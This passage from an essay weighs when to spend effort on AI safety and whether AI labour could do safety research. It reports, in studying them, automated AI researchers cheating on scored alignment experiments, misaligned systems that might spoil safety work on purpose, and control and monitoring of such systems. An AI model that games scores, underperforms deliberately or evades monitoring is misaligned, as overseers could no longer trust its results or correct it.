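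Suppose such a crash comes in 2028, a company automates its own research in 2033, and a government decides in 2041 whether AI systems may command its police. Each of these could be a crunch time by Hadshar's definition. But someone who saved all their effort for 2033 would miss 2028, when legislators were willing to listen, and might have retired before the 2041 decision.

Different groups may also have their peaks at different times, although Hadshar thought it unlikely that individuals' curves would differ wildly. A US official who controls chip exports has the most influence while China can't make advanced chips at home. An engineer at a leading company might have the most influence in the weeks before it lets a new system work on the company's research. Researchers who need dangerous behaviour to study may have to wait until a model shows some.

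The best time to act also depends on the type of work. Forethought notes that backing a candidate for a junior political office is more useful if AI comes late, since the winner needs time to reach a more influential one. The same is true of outreach to students. A 16-year-old who takes an interest in AI safety in 2026 will be 17 in 2027 and 25 in 2035. Her teacher's high-leverage period is now, even if her own comes nine years later, and this is one reason to work on early questions first. An announcement that "crunch time has started" would therefore reach some people years too late and others too early.

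### The whole era as the crunch

Yudkowsky's crunch time spans a few decades, so he doesn't need to identify the right year. In the *Transcription of Eliezer's January 2010 video Q&A*, he says it is crunch time for the "intergalactic civilization" whose existence depends on people alive now. Those decades are very short and very important compared with everything that might follow. On a graph of importance over thousands of years, they are a thin spike, but on a graph of only those decades, the curve could be flat.

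Yudkowsky also gave a reason to keep effort steady within the era. He expected that if AI safety suddenly became fashionable and attracted billions of dollars, the result would probably be "anti-science". He thought few people can work well on a problem without quick feedback on their mistakes, and that confident newcomers would drown out those who can.

### Whether short timelines have more leverage

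A timeline is the time until powerful AI arrives. People who expect a crunch time soon often argue that everyone should plan for short timelines. Forethought tests this argument by comparing three possible worlds, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Hadshar's model instead compares moments within one world. The two comparisons are connected because, if each improvement in AI is hard to find, AI arrives later and also progresses more slowly once it automates research. A late crunch time would therefore probably last longer and have a lower peak.

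There are several reasons to plan for 2027. Few people are preparing for it, and the risk of an AI takeover is probably higher, so there is more risk to remove. The AI safety community has close ties to the companies that lead now, and those ties would matter less if a government project or a Chinese company took the lead. Every extra year before superintelligence is another year in which an engineered pandemic or a war between great powers could happen.

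Later dates have advantages too. The effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety, has grown by roughly 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, it would be two to six times as large after eight more years. People would understand the problem better and have more time to train researchers and found organisations. With a slower takeoff, they might be able to use AI systems of about human ability for a long time. But governments and other philanthropists would also have had longer to act, so there might be less risk left for the community to reduce.

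Taylor and MacAskill think the usual argument leaves out how good the future would be without a takeover. They calculate the value of work to prevent a takeover by multiplying the reduction in takeover risk by the expected value of the future without one. They estimated that expected value as the product of four probabilities: that no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling nearly everything, that no other catastrophe derails civilisation, that people with good enough values hold some power, and that those people avoid settling on bad ideas and manage to strike deals with others.

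For example, Taylor estimates the first of these for the 2027 world by giving China a 10% chance of a decisive advantage over everyone else, and a 50% chance that extreme concentration of power follows if it does. For the United States, she uses 85% and 22%. The combined risk is about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power. She and MacAskill estimated the other probabilities separately and got these results, on a scale where 1 is the best achievable future.

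| AI fully automates AI research by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Taylor's estimate of the value of the 2027 world is about five times MacAskill's, but both give the 2035 world the highest value. Rapid change raises the risk of a small group seizing power in the 2027 world, and authoritarian governments have more influence in the 2045 world. On these figures, reducing takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world does as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 points (Taylor) or 1.5 points (MacAskill) in the 2027 world.

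The probability of each world also matters. Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance to 2027 and a 40% chance to 2035, and could reduce the risk by 3 points in the first and 1 point in the second. With Taylor's values, planning for 2027 is worth 0.1 × 3 × 0.21 = 0.063, and planning for 2035 is worth 0.4 × 1 × 0.27 = 0.108. She should plan for 2035, even though she could cut the risk three times as much in 2027.

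Forethought's recommendations depend on the kind of work. Researchers and policymakers who already know the field and want to prevent a takeover should probably focus on short timelines, because they can start at once. Funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully by 2027. People trying to improve the future if no takeover happens should tentatively plan for 2045, because their work only helps if humanity avoids a takeover, which Taylor and MacAskill think is more likely when AI comes late.

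These numbers are very uncertain. Taylor describes several of her inputs as "illegible guesses", and her printed probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16 rather than 0.14. MacAskill says he is particularly unconfident about his figures for the last of the four probabilities. Both say they could easily have ranked 2027 highest if they had made the estimates on a different day. Their reasoning shows that a short timeline does not automatically mean high leverage, but it can't be used to decide how much effort to put into a particular year.

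### A ten-year example

A toy example shows what a planner gains by guessing the right year and loses by guessing wrong. Suppose ten years together hold 100 points of influenceable importance, and returns are linear, so a planner who spends a tenth of her effort in a year collects a tenth of that year's points. She can spread her effort evenly, or she can bet half of it on one year and spread the rest evenly over the other nine. If she bets on a year that holds *x* points, she collects *x*/2 + (100 − *x*)/18 in total.

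| Where the importance lies | Year she bets on | Score if she spreads evenly | Score if she bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 8 holds 70 points, and the other years share the rest equally | 8 | 10 | 37 |
| Every year holds 10 points | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| The early years hold most of it, and year 8 holds 3 points | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Year 8 holds 70 points, and the other years share the rest equally | 5 | 10 | 7 |

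A correct bet gains about 27 points and a wrong one loses about 3, so planning this way doesn't require confidence about the date. If one year is certain to hold 70 points, betting on year 8 gains points on average once the chance that it is the right year exceeds 10%, which is the chance that a year picked at random would be right.

Only an even distribution gives her no reason to concentrate her effort, and most of the alternatives to a late crunch time are uneven too. If Kulveit and his co-authors are right that influence declines over time, she should concentrate on year 1. If year 1 held 40 points, putting half her effort there would score about 23.

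But assuming linear returns makes betting look better than it is. A research field can't train ten times as many good people in one year, and Yudkowsky found that he couldn't work productively on the hardest part of his research two days running. Suppose instead that quadrupling the effort in a year only doubles the result. The bet on year 8 then needs about a 21% chance of being right to beat spreading effort evenly. At a 20% chance, the best plan puts roughly a quarter of the effort into year 8, compared with a tenth under an even spread and twice as much under the bet, and it beats spreading evenly by only about 2%. At a 50% chance, the best plan puts three-quarters of the effort there and does about a third better than spreading evenly.

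## Whether AI labour could be turned to safety work during the period

A planner who saves effort for crunch time is betting that the same effort will do more good then than now. In research, the main reason to expect this is that AI systems will be doing most of the work by then. A company with a few hundred safety researchers could set a hundred thousand AI systems to the same problems, if the systems were good at that work and the company was willing to use them for it instead of for making better AI.

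### Cotra's plan

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that, by default, she expects a company whose systems can automate AI research to put almost all of the systems' labour into better AI, more AI and more chips. Under the plan she described, the company would move a large part of that labour to protective work, and each generation of systems would help people align and control the next.

Alignment comes first, because nobody could rely on misaligned systems for the other work. In cyberdefence, AI systems that are good at finding security flaws would repair those in power grids and weapons before attackers could exploit them. In biodefence, AI systems would help people detect new pathogens, develop treatments and make protective equipment quickly. They could also improve collective decisions, for example by searching a great many possible policies for one that most people would accept, or by helping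 rival powers agree on how to divide resources in space before they raced to seize them.

Many people who worry about AI find it absurd to use the technology that causes the problem to solve it. Cotra replies that people have often done this. For example, cars made drive-by shootings possible, but the police have cars too. She admits that society never faced a deadline of a year or so with cars.

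### What the plan needs from the window

The plan depends on a period when AI systems can do the important safety work but can still be controlled, and nothing guarantees that there will be one. The most important task may be working out how to align a superintelligence, and a system capable of that might already be hard to control. Cotra is more hopeful because much of safety research resembles ordinary machine-learning research. Among her friends, the people who get big speedups from AI are safety researchers. Systems might therefore take over much of the work while they are still far from superhuman in other ways.

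People also have to anticipate the window, because a company can't move a large part of its work quickly. How much a late start matters depends on the kind of work. In the invented example of a 15-month window, where research speed doubles with each year's worth of progress, AI systems do most of their research near the end. If a company gave safety a fixed share of its AI labour but started three months late, it would lose a fifth of the window but only about 9% of the safety research. If it started six months late, it would lose 40% of the window and about 20% of the research. But a bigger workforce can't shorten an experiment that has to run for a year, so even a short delay could rule it out.

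Finally, the window has to last at least six months to a year without a drastic slowdown, and Cotra's default of about 12 months leaves little margin. The plan fails if AI crosses some threshold of generality and becomes vastly superhuman within days or weeks, because nobody would have time to redirect anything and probably nobody would notice until it was too late. This could happen even if progress had been gradual up to that point. Cotra imagines narrow systems searching almost blindly through training methods and finding one that quickly produces a general superintelligence. She compares these systems to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins very well but isn't broadly aware of the world.

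### Whether the systems would have the right skills

The plan could also fail without a jump, if AI systems were very good at AI research but of little use for anything else. Cotra's interviewer pointed out that these narrow systems might be harmless, but they might eventually build a harmful general system.

Companies are likely to produce AI systems with uneven abilities, because developers train AI most easily on tasks where they can check success quickly. A reader can approve a well-written plan for a vaccine programme in an hour, but it takes a year to find out whether an AI system can manage the thousands of people and robots who carry it out. Cotra expects AI to be worse at tasks that are less like software engineering and machine-learning research, which would make it weaker at moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design. AI labour would therefore probably be more useful for alignment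 and cyberdefence than for collective decisions.

Dangerous skills might also arrive before protective ones. Someone could train a specialised model to design more harmful viruses before any system understood medicine and society well enough to find countermeasures. Even a good countermeasure might not be enough, because AI could design an excellent protective device but be no help in running the factories needed to make 10 billion of them. Cotra accepts this, and it is one reason she wants people to begin slow physical work early.

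Her reply to the general problem is that AI systems at crunch time are, by definition, very good at AI research, so people can use them to improve AI at whatever it does badly. A company could have them produce training data, training methods and supporting software for a system that is good at biodefence or moral philosophy. This might not be worth the effort today, but it could be once the company had far more research labour.

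Training can fill some gaps in AI skills more easily than others. Trainers need a way to tell better work from worse, and biodefence often provides one, since a sensor either detects a pathogen or misses it. In moral philosophy, experts disagree about what a good answer looks like, and a larger workforce can't resolve that disagreement. Filling the gaps would also take up part of the period and use labour that could have gone directly to safety work.

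### What automated researchers managed in 2026

In experiments in 2026, AI's performance on alignment research depended heavily on whether a computer could score the work.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model trains a stronger one, as people might one day have to train systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 1 means it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days on the most promising earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five more days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

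Their best method also worked on new tasks, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. But when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the improvement was not statistically significant. Some of the copies cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and told the pupil to always pick that answer. Anthropic disqualified those entries. It had chosen this research problem because a single objective score makes it unusually easy to automate. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the experiment, that alignment has far more exciting research directions than people to work on them. Even limited automation could therefore matter.

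*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods for a small open model, testing them and reading one another's results. Each method trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip.

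Chen and his co-authors measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result each method closed on three to five benchmarks, and took the geometric mean as its score. A method that closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 27%. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

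The best method for each failure beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the AI researchers had never seen, and it still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the gains were sometimes modest. When Chen and his co-authors tested parts of the set-up on sycophancy, the complete system closed less than a third of the gap.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the best AI method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The AI researchers cost about $4 an hour each, so a full run of five cost at most $960 plus chips, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200.

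Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest between the people and the AI. The people had one attempt and couldn't revise it, while the AI figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. A monitor also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 AI attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the AI researcher resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

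In the experiment closest to Cotra's plan, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It raised the model's alignment score to 65% in about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8 scores 72% after all of Anthropic's alignment training. So one generation of AI did much of the measurable work of aligning the next. But Sonnet 5 had two large advantages, because the early version had already received some alignment training and the score came from the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve on.

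In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work that no benchmark can score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, which is close to alignment, and the other was about detecting when the data fed to a model have changed in kind. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power to write a paper on each. The original authors reviewed Claude's papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

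The AI did all the engineering without help. It reviewed the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 co-authors who answered had expected it to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve. But it lacked judgement about what to do with the results. In both projects it began with sensible hypotheses, much like the human authors' early ideas, then dropped them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. In one project it planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Every draft failed its own review process, and it responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. It finished both projects with more than half of its model budget unspent.

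Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent its whole budget in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that an intelligence explosion is close, which they disclose. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model and plans to use newer models next, so the result applies to mid-2026 and may not last. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a separate evaluation of long AI research tasks, also concludes that current agents work "more like engineering optimizers than fully autonomous researchers".

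If crunch time began with systems like these, AI labour would help a great deal with failures researchers can already measure, but much less with others. Chen and his co-authors add a reason to expect the lag in safety research that worries Cotton-Barratt. Harder failures may appear only when an AI system works by itself for days, so each test would take far longer than 30 minutes. Alignment could then keep improving throughout the window while falling further behind capabilities.

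### Helpers that people can't trust

A misaligned AI system might do the work badly on purpose. Cotra disagreed with her interviewer's view that this would matter most for alignment research and that people could use AI more safely on other problems. A system that hoped to take over might want to threaten people with a bioweapon later, so it would have a reason to do poor work on biodefence too. It would even have a reason to spoil efforts to help people think more clearly, because clearer thinkers might notice that it was misaligned.

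People could check everything such a system did, but that would slow the work down. If they checked too little, they would be giving it the power to take over. Control techniques are ways of getting useful work from AI systems that may be misaligned, mainly by monitoring and restricting them. Cotra is fairly optimistic that these techniques will work on early systems. If the techniques failed, AI systems might help only with making better AI, and people would have to do the safety work themselves, even if they had managed to slow everything down.

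Honest AI systems could also mislead people. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute consider a chain in which each AI system helps people judge whether the next one is safe to use. That requires tasks that people often judge wrongly, such as deciding what a test on a small model implies for a much more powerful one. If developers train AI systems that do research to win human approval on such tasks, the remaining mistakes will be mostly the kind that people miss.

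Some of these mistakes would be very unlike human ones. An AI researcher might name an evaluation file "scheming_test.py", revealing its purpose to the model being tested. AI researchers also share the same weights and training, so they may all make the same mistake. Suppose people think a new system is 50% likely to be secretly working against them, and ten AI-written papers each provide evidence that doubles the odds that it is safe. If the papers were independent, the risk would fall to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and provide no evidence if it is, the risk is still about 5%. People who treated the papers as independent would then underestimate the risk by a factor of 50, even if each paper was careful and correct in its own terms.

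Later experiments usually expose mistakes like this in physics, but in alignment people may discover them only after they have released a misaligned system. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies, though they think both have serious unsolved problems. Developers could train AI on research tasks that people can judge and hope that the skill carries over, or break a hard judgement into parts that people can check.

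Their argument is mostly theoretical, and nobody knows how often such errors would get through. In a small example from the NeurIPS experiment, several attempts at a detector failed and the AI concluded that no such detector could exist. One reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy, which he caught because he had spent months on the same question. Reviewers in crunch time might have thousands of papers to check, most of them on questions they haven't studied in that depth.

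### Whether the companies would do it

Cotra says that the public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AI systems a growing part in making later systems safe. Some of the companies are more explicit than others about expecting a special period in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research. Anthropic's experiments are consistent with giving AI a part in safety work, since they test whether Claude can help align its successors, but they don't commit the company to using Claude that way during such a period.

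She thinks the plan is most likely to fail because the companies won't carry it out. If a company had the equivalent of 100,000 very clever people, perhaps only 100 of them would work on safety. That might still be more labour than the company's human safety team provides, but it would be only 0.1% of the total. Competitors would be close behind, and moving systems to safety work would leave fewer working to stay ahead. Wiblin noted in his summary of the interview that no company had said what fraction of its AI labour it would redirect.

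In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of about human ability and run it at a huge scale. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never come near the promised 20%. Leike later joined Anthropic, where he is one of Wen's co-authors on the weak-to-strong experiment.

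Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, it would have covered a shrinking share of the company's computing power. If a company's computing power triples every year, a fifth of what it has today will be only about 2% of what it has in two years. A pledge of a fixed share of total computing power at any given time would grow with the total, but outsiders would need regular figures to check it.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee them and how the company divides its computing power. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. That is 60 times the share in Cotra's pessimistic example, although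 computing power is not the same as AI labour. The figure is also an estimate for a single week, and Anthropic is free to change the share. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if companies coordinate to slow frontier AI development, which suggests that competition affects them.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that new safety monitoring had raised OpenAI's use of computing power by about 20%. This measures something different from the company's earlier 20% figure. Monitoring AI systems is useful, but it doesn't produce the research that the Superalignment team was supposed to do.

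In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposes that companies commit, before the pressure peaks, to giving safety a quarter of their computing power once their models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra scores 169, and the AI Futures Project's model estimates that AI will outperform the top human experts at about 210. ptd bases the 25% figure on nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of the cost of building a plant. The comparison is loose because engineers know how to make a reactor safe, while nobody yet knows how much research alignment needs. ptd thinks 25% is obviously not enough but defends it as a figure that companies might accept.

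A company might lose little by promising early to give safety research a fixed share of its computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Among the fixed shares that Gan tested, committing before anyone knows how well safety research will work does little harm, unless safety work also makes AI more capable. That exception may be common, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful. Safety work also does more good in the model when it is done early, because the knowledge reduces the danger from every later system. Compared with full-speed development, early safety work using computing power taken from customers cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another.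 The direction of these results is more believable than their size, which depends on guesses about how much safety research achieves.

Governments could require companies to spend a share of their AI labour on safety, but Cotra sees practical problems. A law that gave half the computing power to safety would have to define safety research, and inspectors would need enough technical knowledge to challenge a team leader's account of the team's work. If the companies agreed on a share among themselves, they would probably break competition law. She would rather see them raise the share steadily as AI improves, because large companies are bad at sudden changes. A company that already gave safety 20% of its AI labour when crunch time began would face far less argument than one that still had to raise its share from 1%.

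### Whether human work adds to AI work or multiplies it

If AI will do most safety research during crunch time, that raises the question of what human researchers should do now. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an alignment researcher, had often heard that most of the work that counts will happen in crunch time and that present work is marginal. In his 2025 post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, he argued that this view assumes the contributions of human and AI research simply add together.

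In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain total amount of research. People do some, AI does much more, and only the sum matters. In the multiplicative model, people become managers who direct AI researchers and judge their results, so better human understanding makes all the AI work more useful.

Suppose people do 10 units of research before crunch time and AI then does 1,000. In the additive model, one more unit of human research raises the total from 1,010 to 1,011, or about 0.1%. In the multiplicative model, it raises the total from 10,000 (10 × 1,000) to 11,000, or 10%. The proportional gain is about 100 times as large in the multiplicative model.

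Someone who believes the additive model should work on getting AI systems to do research safely, or on buying time until they can. Someone who believes the multiplicative model should become an expert and pursue ambitious ideas that the next generation of AI won't make obsolete.

A reader agreed that supervision matters but disagreed that expertise is the way to improve it. He didn't expect human expertise to be the bottleneck for long. He thought the bigger obstacle would be that companies couldn't safely deploy their strongest models, so he favoured better ways of overseeing AI, which would help with every research problem. Someone replied that nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe, so nobody can say when better oversight has made a stronger model as safe as a weaker one. The reader answered that it would be enough if the company's safety team was equally worried by the two models.

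Another reader said that language models were useful to him only on subjects he already nearly understood, because on other subjects he couldn't spot a convincing wrong answer. He suggested that AI multiplies a person's competence, and that competence can be negative. If so, a manager who can't tell good alignment research from bad would do more harm with a thousand AI researchers than with one.

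The 2026 experiments support each model for a different kind of work. Chen and his co-authors started 30 runs from human researchers' ideas and compared them with 30 in which the AI chose its own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so human guidance added little on problems with a clear score. But people had chosen the failures and the benchmarks. The AI researchers needed benchmarks to aim at, and when they had only one, their methods didn't work elsewhere. Human work on measurement therefore multiplies AI work even where human ideas about training don't.

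On the open-ended questions that Kirgis and his colleagues set, the AI lacked the judgement that a human research manager would supply. In its own reviews, the AI found many of the faults that the experts found, but it treated them as no more important than dozens of minor complaints. An expert could have told it on the first day which faults were fatal.

The multiplicative model is therefore a good guide to the beginning of crunch time, while people still direct the work. It would lose its advantage if AI systems learned to supervise one another well, which could happen before crunch time ends. For someone choosing a project in 2026, this favours skills and tools that will be useful from the first month. A researcher who spends two years building good tests for a kind of deception that nobody can yet measure gives every later AI researcher something to work on. A slightly better training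 method for a failure that already has benchmarks is a riskier project, because five copies of an AI system may produce a better one in an afternoon.

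## What to prepare in advance and what to leave for later

Tyre listed preparations for final crunch time 20 months before the release of ChatGPT, so readers can now compare his advice to how researchers work with strong AI tools.

### Getting people ready

Tyre wanted alignment researchers to have access to the most capable systems and to hold positions from which their findings would reach the systems that companies deploy. Access matters more now than when he wrote, because so much safety research consists of experiments on strong models. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a company far ahead of its rivals might sell only weaker products and keep its best system for itself. Outside researchers would then spend crunch time studying models weaker than the company's best.

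He also wanted researchers to finish their studying beforehand, so that nobody had to learn a new field in the last months. That advice now matters somewhat less for facts and standard techniques, since a language model can explain them in minutes. Deep understanding of a subject is as valuable as before, since people still have to judge the answers. Good research habits have probably become more valuable. The AI in the NeurIPS experiment was poor at choosing a method and at telling serious faults from minor ones, so a team that is good at both will get more out of the same tools.

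Tyre worried that people would use each new research tool only for the tasks they had done with the last one. His forecast of how often new tools would arrive was close, and the 2026 experiments on automated research used at least four different models. Anyone who has switched between such systems in ordinary work has already had the practice he recommended.

His most unusual proposal was to spend a week or a month every year working with no regard to cost. Some ways of getting more done are too expensive in normal life but would be worth the money during crunch time, and people should find out beforehand which ones help. His own example was an assistant always in the room, so that he could talk through a problem as soon as he got stuck. A chatbot now does part of that job for almost nothing, and the expensive option in 2026 is AI labour. Chen and his co-authors paid about $4 an hour for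 each of their AI researchers, so 50 of them working around the clock for a week would cost about $34,000, plus the cost of chips. A safety researcher who tried this before crunch time would learn how many she could direct while still understanding their results.

One reader suggested that researchers keep a diary of everything they do and think, so that a later model could read it and point out a paper they had missed. The reader had GPT-4 in mind. Ord mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol can take in a million tokens at once. That is about 750,000 words, enough for a diary of 2,000 words a day for a year.

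AI tools have changed much less about rest. Tyre thought ambitious people tend to work past the point where extra hours do harm, grudgingly taking only enough rest to keep functioning, which is less than they need to be most productive. He wanted everyone to find their best amount by experiment while mistakes still did little harm. He didn't know how to prepare people to stay steady while the future seemed to depend on them, but he suggested meditation or perhaps facing physical danger. Someone replied that armies need the same quality in their officers and medics and may get it mostly by choosing the right people. If so, the useful preparation is to decide early who should be in charge.

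Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at the research group AI Impacts and later founded the AI Futures Project, proposed fire drills. A team would spend a day or a week pretending that some event had happened. For example, DeepMind has announced a system that passes the Turing test and will demonstrate it in a week, two journalists want interviews, and there is an emergency meeting that evening. He also suggested sudden drills in which people try to meet two months' goals in one week. AI Impacts never got around to testing the idea, so there is no evidence that it works. It still looks like the best suggestion in the discussion, because a drill takes only a few days and can reveal gaps in the other preparations. In 2026 a company's safety team could pretend that its newest model had started doing most of the company's research that morning, and try to agree by evening on the first ten problems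 to give it.

Another reader proposed a reserve of people who would keep their ordinary jobs and move to alignment when somebody declared crunch time. BioNTech made a similar switch when it turned from working on cancer to making a Covid vaccine. But a reserve needs an agreed signal, and the reader feared that arguments over whether to send it would use up much of the available time. AI labour has also reduced what a clever generalist could add at short notice. The most useful members would be people with something an AI system can't quickly acquire, such as a virologist who runs a secure laboratory or a former official whom ministers trust.

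### Work that cannot be hurried

Trust like that takes years to build, however much AI labour is available. Cotra thinks the right plan is often to specialise now in whatever AI systems will be worst at during crunch time. Her main example is the physical infrastructure for stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines, which takes a long time to build. AI might still have little advantage in building it by the time AI is good at the dangerous things the stockpile protects against. Once crunch time has started, with perhaps 12 months left, she would concentrate on work that produces results quickly.

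Suppose a stockpile takes four years to build, and crunch time is equally likely to begin in any of the next ten years. If work starts now, there is a 60% chance that the stockpile will be ready in time, but if work starts in two years, the chance falls to 40%. A huge AI workforce might make up for a two-year delay on a research question, but it can't do so for the stockpile unless it can also run factories.

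Official procedures have long lead times too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how a key US meeting on whether to authorise the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use took place almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly because the Food and Drug Administration has to publish notice of such meetings at least 15 days ahead. By the end of the invented 15-month window, research runs eight times as fast as today, so 15 days would contain about four months of progress at today's pace. The law fixes the notice period, so an AI adviser can't shorten it, but a legislature could do so in advance.

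Organisations also need time to learn how to use AI labour. Cotra wanted Open Philanthropy, the foundation she advised at the time, to keep testing whether AI could do the foundation's own work and the work it paid others to do. If AI proved very good at mathematics, for example, the foundation might move its technical grants toward more mathematical kinds of safety research. A funder that had run these tests for years would have records of when the results changed, and staff used to acting on them.

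*Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), by the safety researcher Josh Clymer, is a playbook for an imaginary responsible AI developer called Magma. Clymer advises Magma to scale up its models aggressively and spend most of its safety resources on preparation until AI meaningfully speeds up its software research. This preparation is mainly raising awareness of the risks, getting ready to obtain safety research from AI systems, and planning for extreme security.

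Security probably takes the longest of these. A company that wants to stop a hostile state from stealing its models may need different buildings, different hardware and stricter checks on staff, and it can't arrange all that in the month when the models become worth stealing. The advice to scale aggressively is much easier to dispute. It makes sense only if a careful company gains enough from staying near the front to justify adding to the race, and if it actually uses its AI labour for safety when crunch time comes. OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team is a reason to doubt the second condition.

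### The just-in-time rule

Research questions differ from stockpiles because AI labour might answer many of them. People who work on AI strategy use "punting" to mean leaving a question until more or better labour is available.

*Which questions can't we punt?*, a post from Forethought, proposes that strategy researchers work first on what people must decide before AI multiplies research capacity. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who made the argument about the safety tax, and his co-authors start from the premise that the field has more open questions than it has people or time for. At some point AI will end that shortage. Additional research done today could then turn out to be worth a tiny fraction of what it seems to be worth now, unless it helps before that point or makes the point come sooner.

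They define the early period as ending a month or two after strategic research capacity reaches 100 times today's level, which gives the new capacity some time to produce results. They guess this will happen in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. With that capacity, the field would do a year of today's work in less than four days.

The rule assumes some continuity in AI progress, so that small transformations tend to come before the large ones they resemble. It also depends on the order in which AI gains its abilities. If AI becomes good at strategic research late, people will have to handle many changes by themselves first. If it becomes good at it sooner, the early period may be short and fairly quiet. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors don't claim to know which will happen.

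Most of the questions they would work on now are about the next few years, such as whether the AI industry will shrink to a few companies able to build the largest models, whether an AI system could seek power dangerously before superintelligence exists, and how early AI will affect the institutions people rely on. They think people have to work out in advance which checks and balances will stop working once AI plays a large part in society, because by the time people learn this from experience it will be too late. They would also study which uses of AI to speed up or delay, and they suspect that changing the order in which these uses arrive may be one of the most powerful options available.

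They would look beyond the early period only far enough to decide what position would be good to be in when it ends. Most of the change AI brings may come after the world economy has grown a hundredfold, but they doubt anyone can reason reliably about that time and work back to what should happen now.

One proposal for later issues is to assume that a question can wait until someone gives a reason why it can't. An area's importance, or the lack of people working on it, isn't a sufficient reason. In most areas, this leaves some questions to work on now and others for later.

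| Area | Leave for later | Work on now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent AI agents | Rules for weaker AI systems that could lead to better rules later |
| Alignment | Plans that drop a superintelligence into a world much like today's | Risks from early systems, and ways to make those systems safe enough for harder work |
| Coups | Direct defences against coups that need very strong AI | Nearer-term coups, and coalitions that will guard against later ones |
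| Space | How to divide galaxies and enforce the division | Useful concepts, coalitions and some scoping |
| Deals with AI systems | Exactly what goals would make a misaligned system accept a deal | Whether systems able to make deals will appear before people want to make them |
| AI welfare | Exactly how companies should respond to what AI systems report about themselves | Which early decisions would be hard to reverse, and what the public may come to believe |

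Even when they leave a question for later, they would often do a little work on it now to get a first answer, in case they have misjudged how long it can wait. They also allow for early work on foundational questions, such as what sort of thing an AI system is and how beings of vastly different abilities could live together well. AI may learn to do research within a fixed set of concepts before it can devise good new ones, and some concepts may need years of thought that adding workers can't shorten. One reader was sceptical because this work seems the slowest to do and the hardest to evaluate. AI may indeed gain these abilities in that order, since in 2026 it did far better on alignment problems with a clear score than on open-ended ones. But that doesn't show that human work on foundations would succeed.

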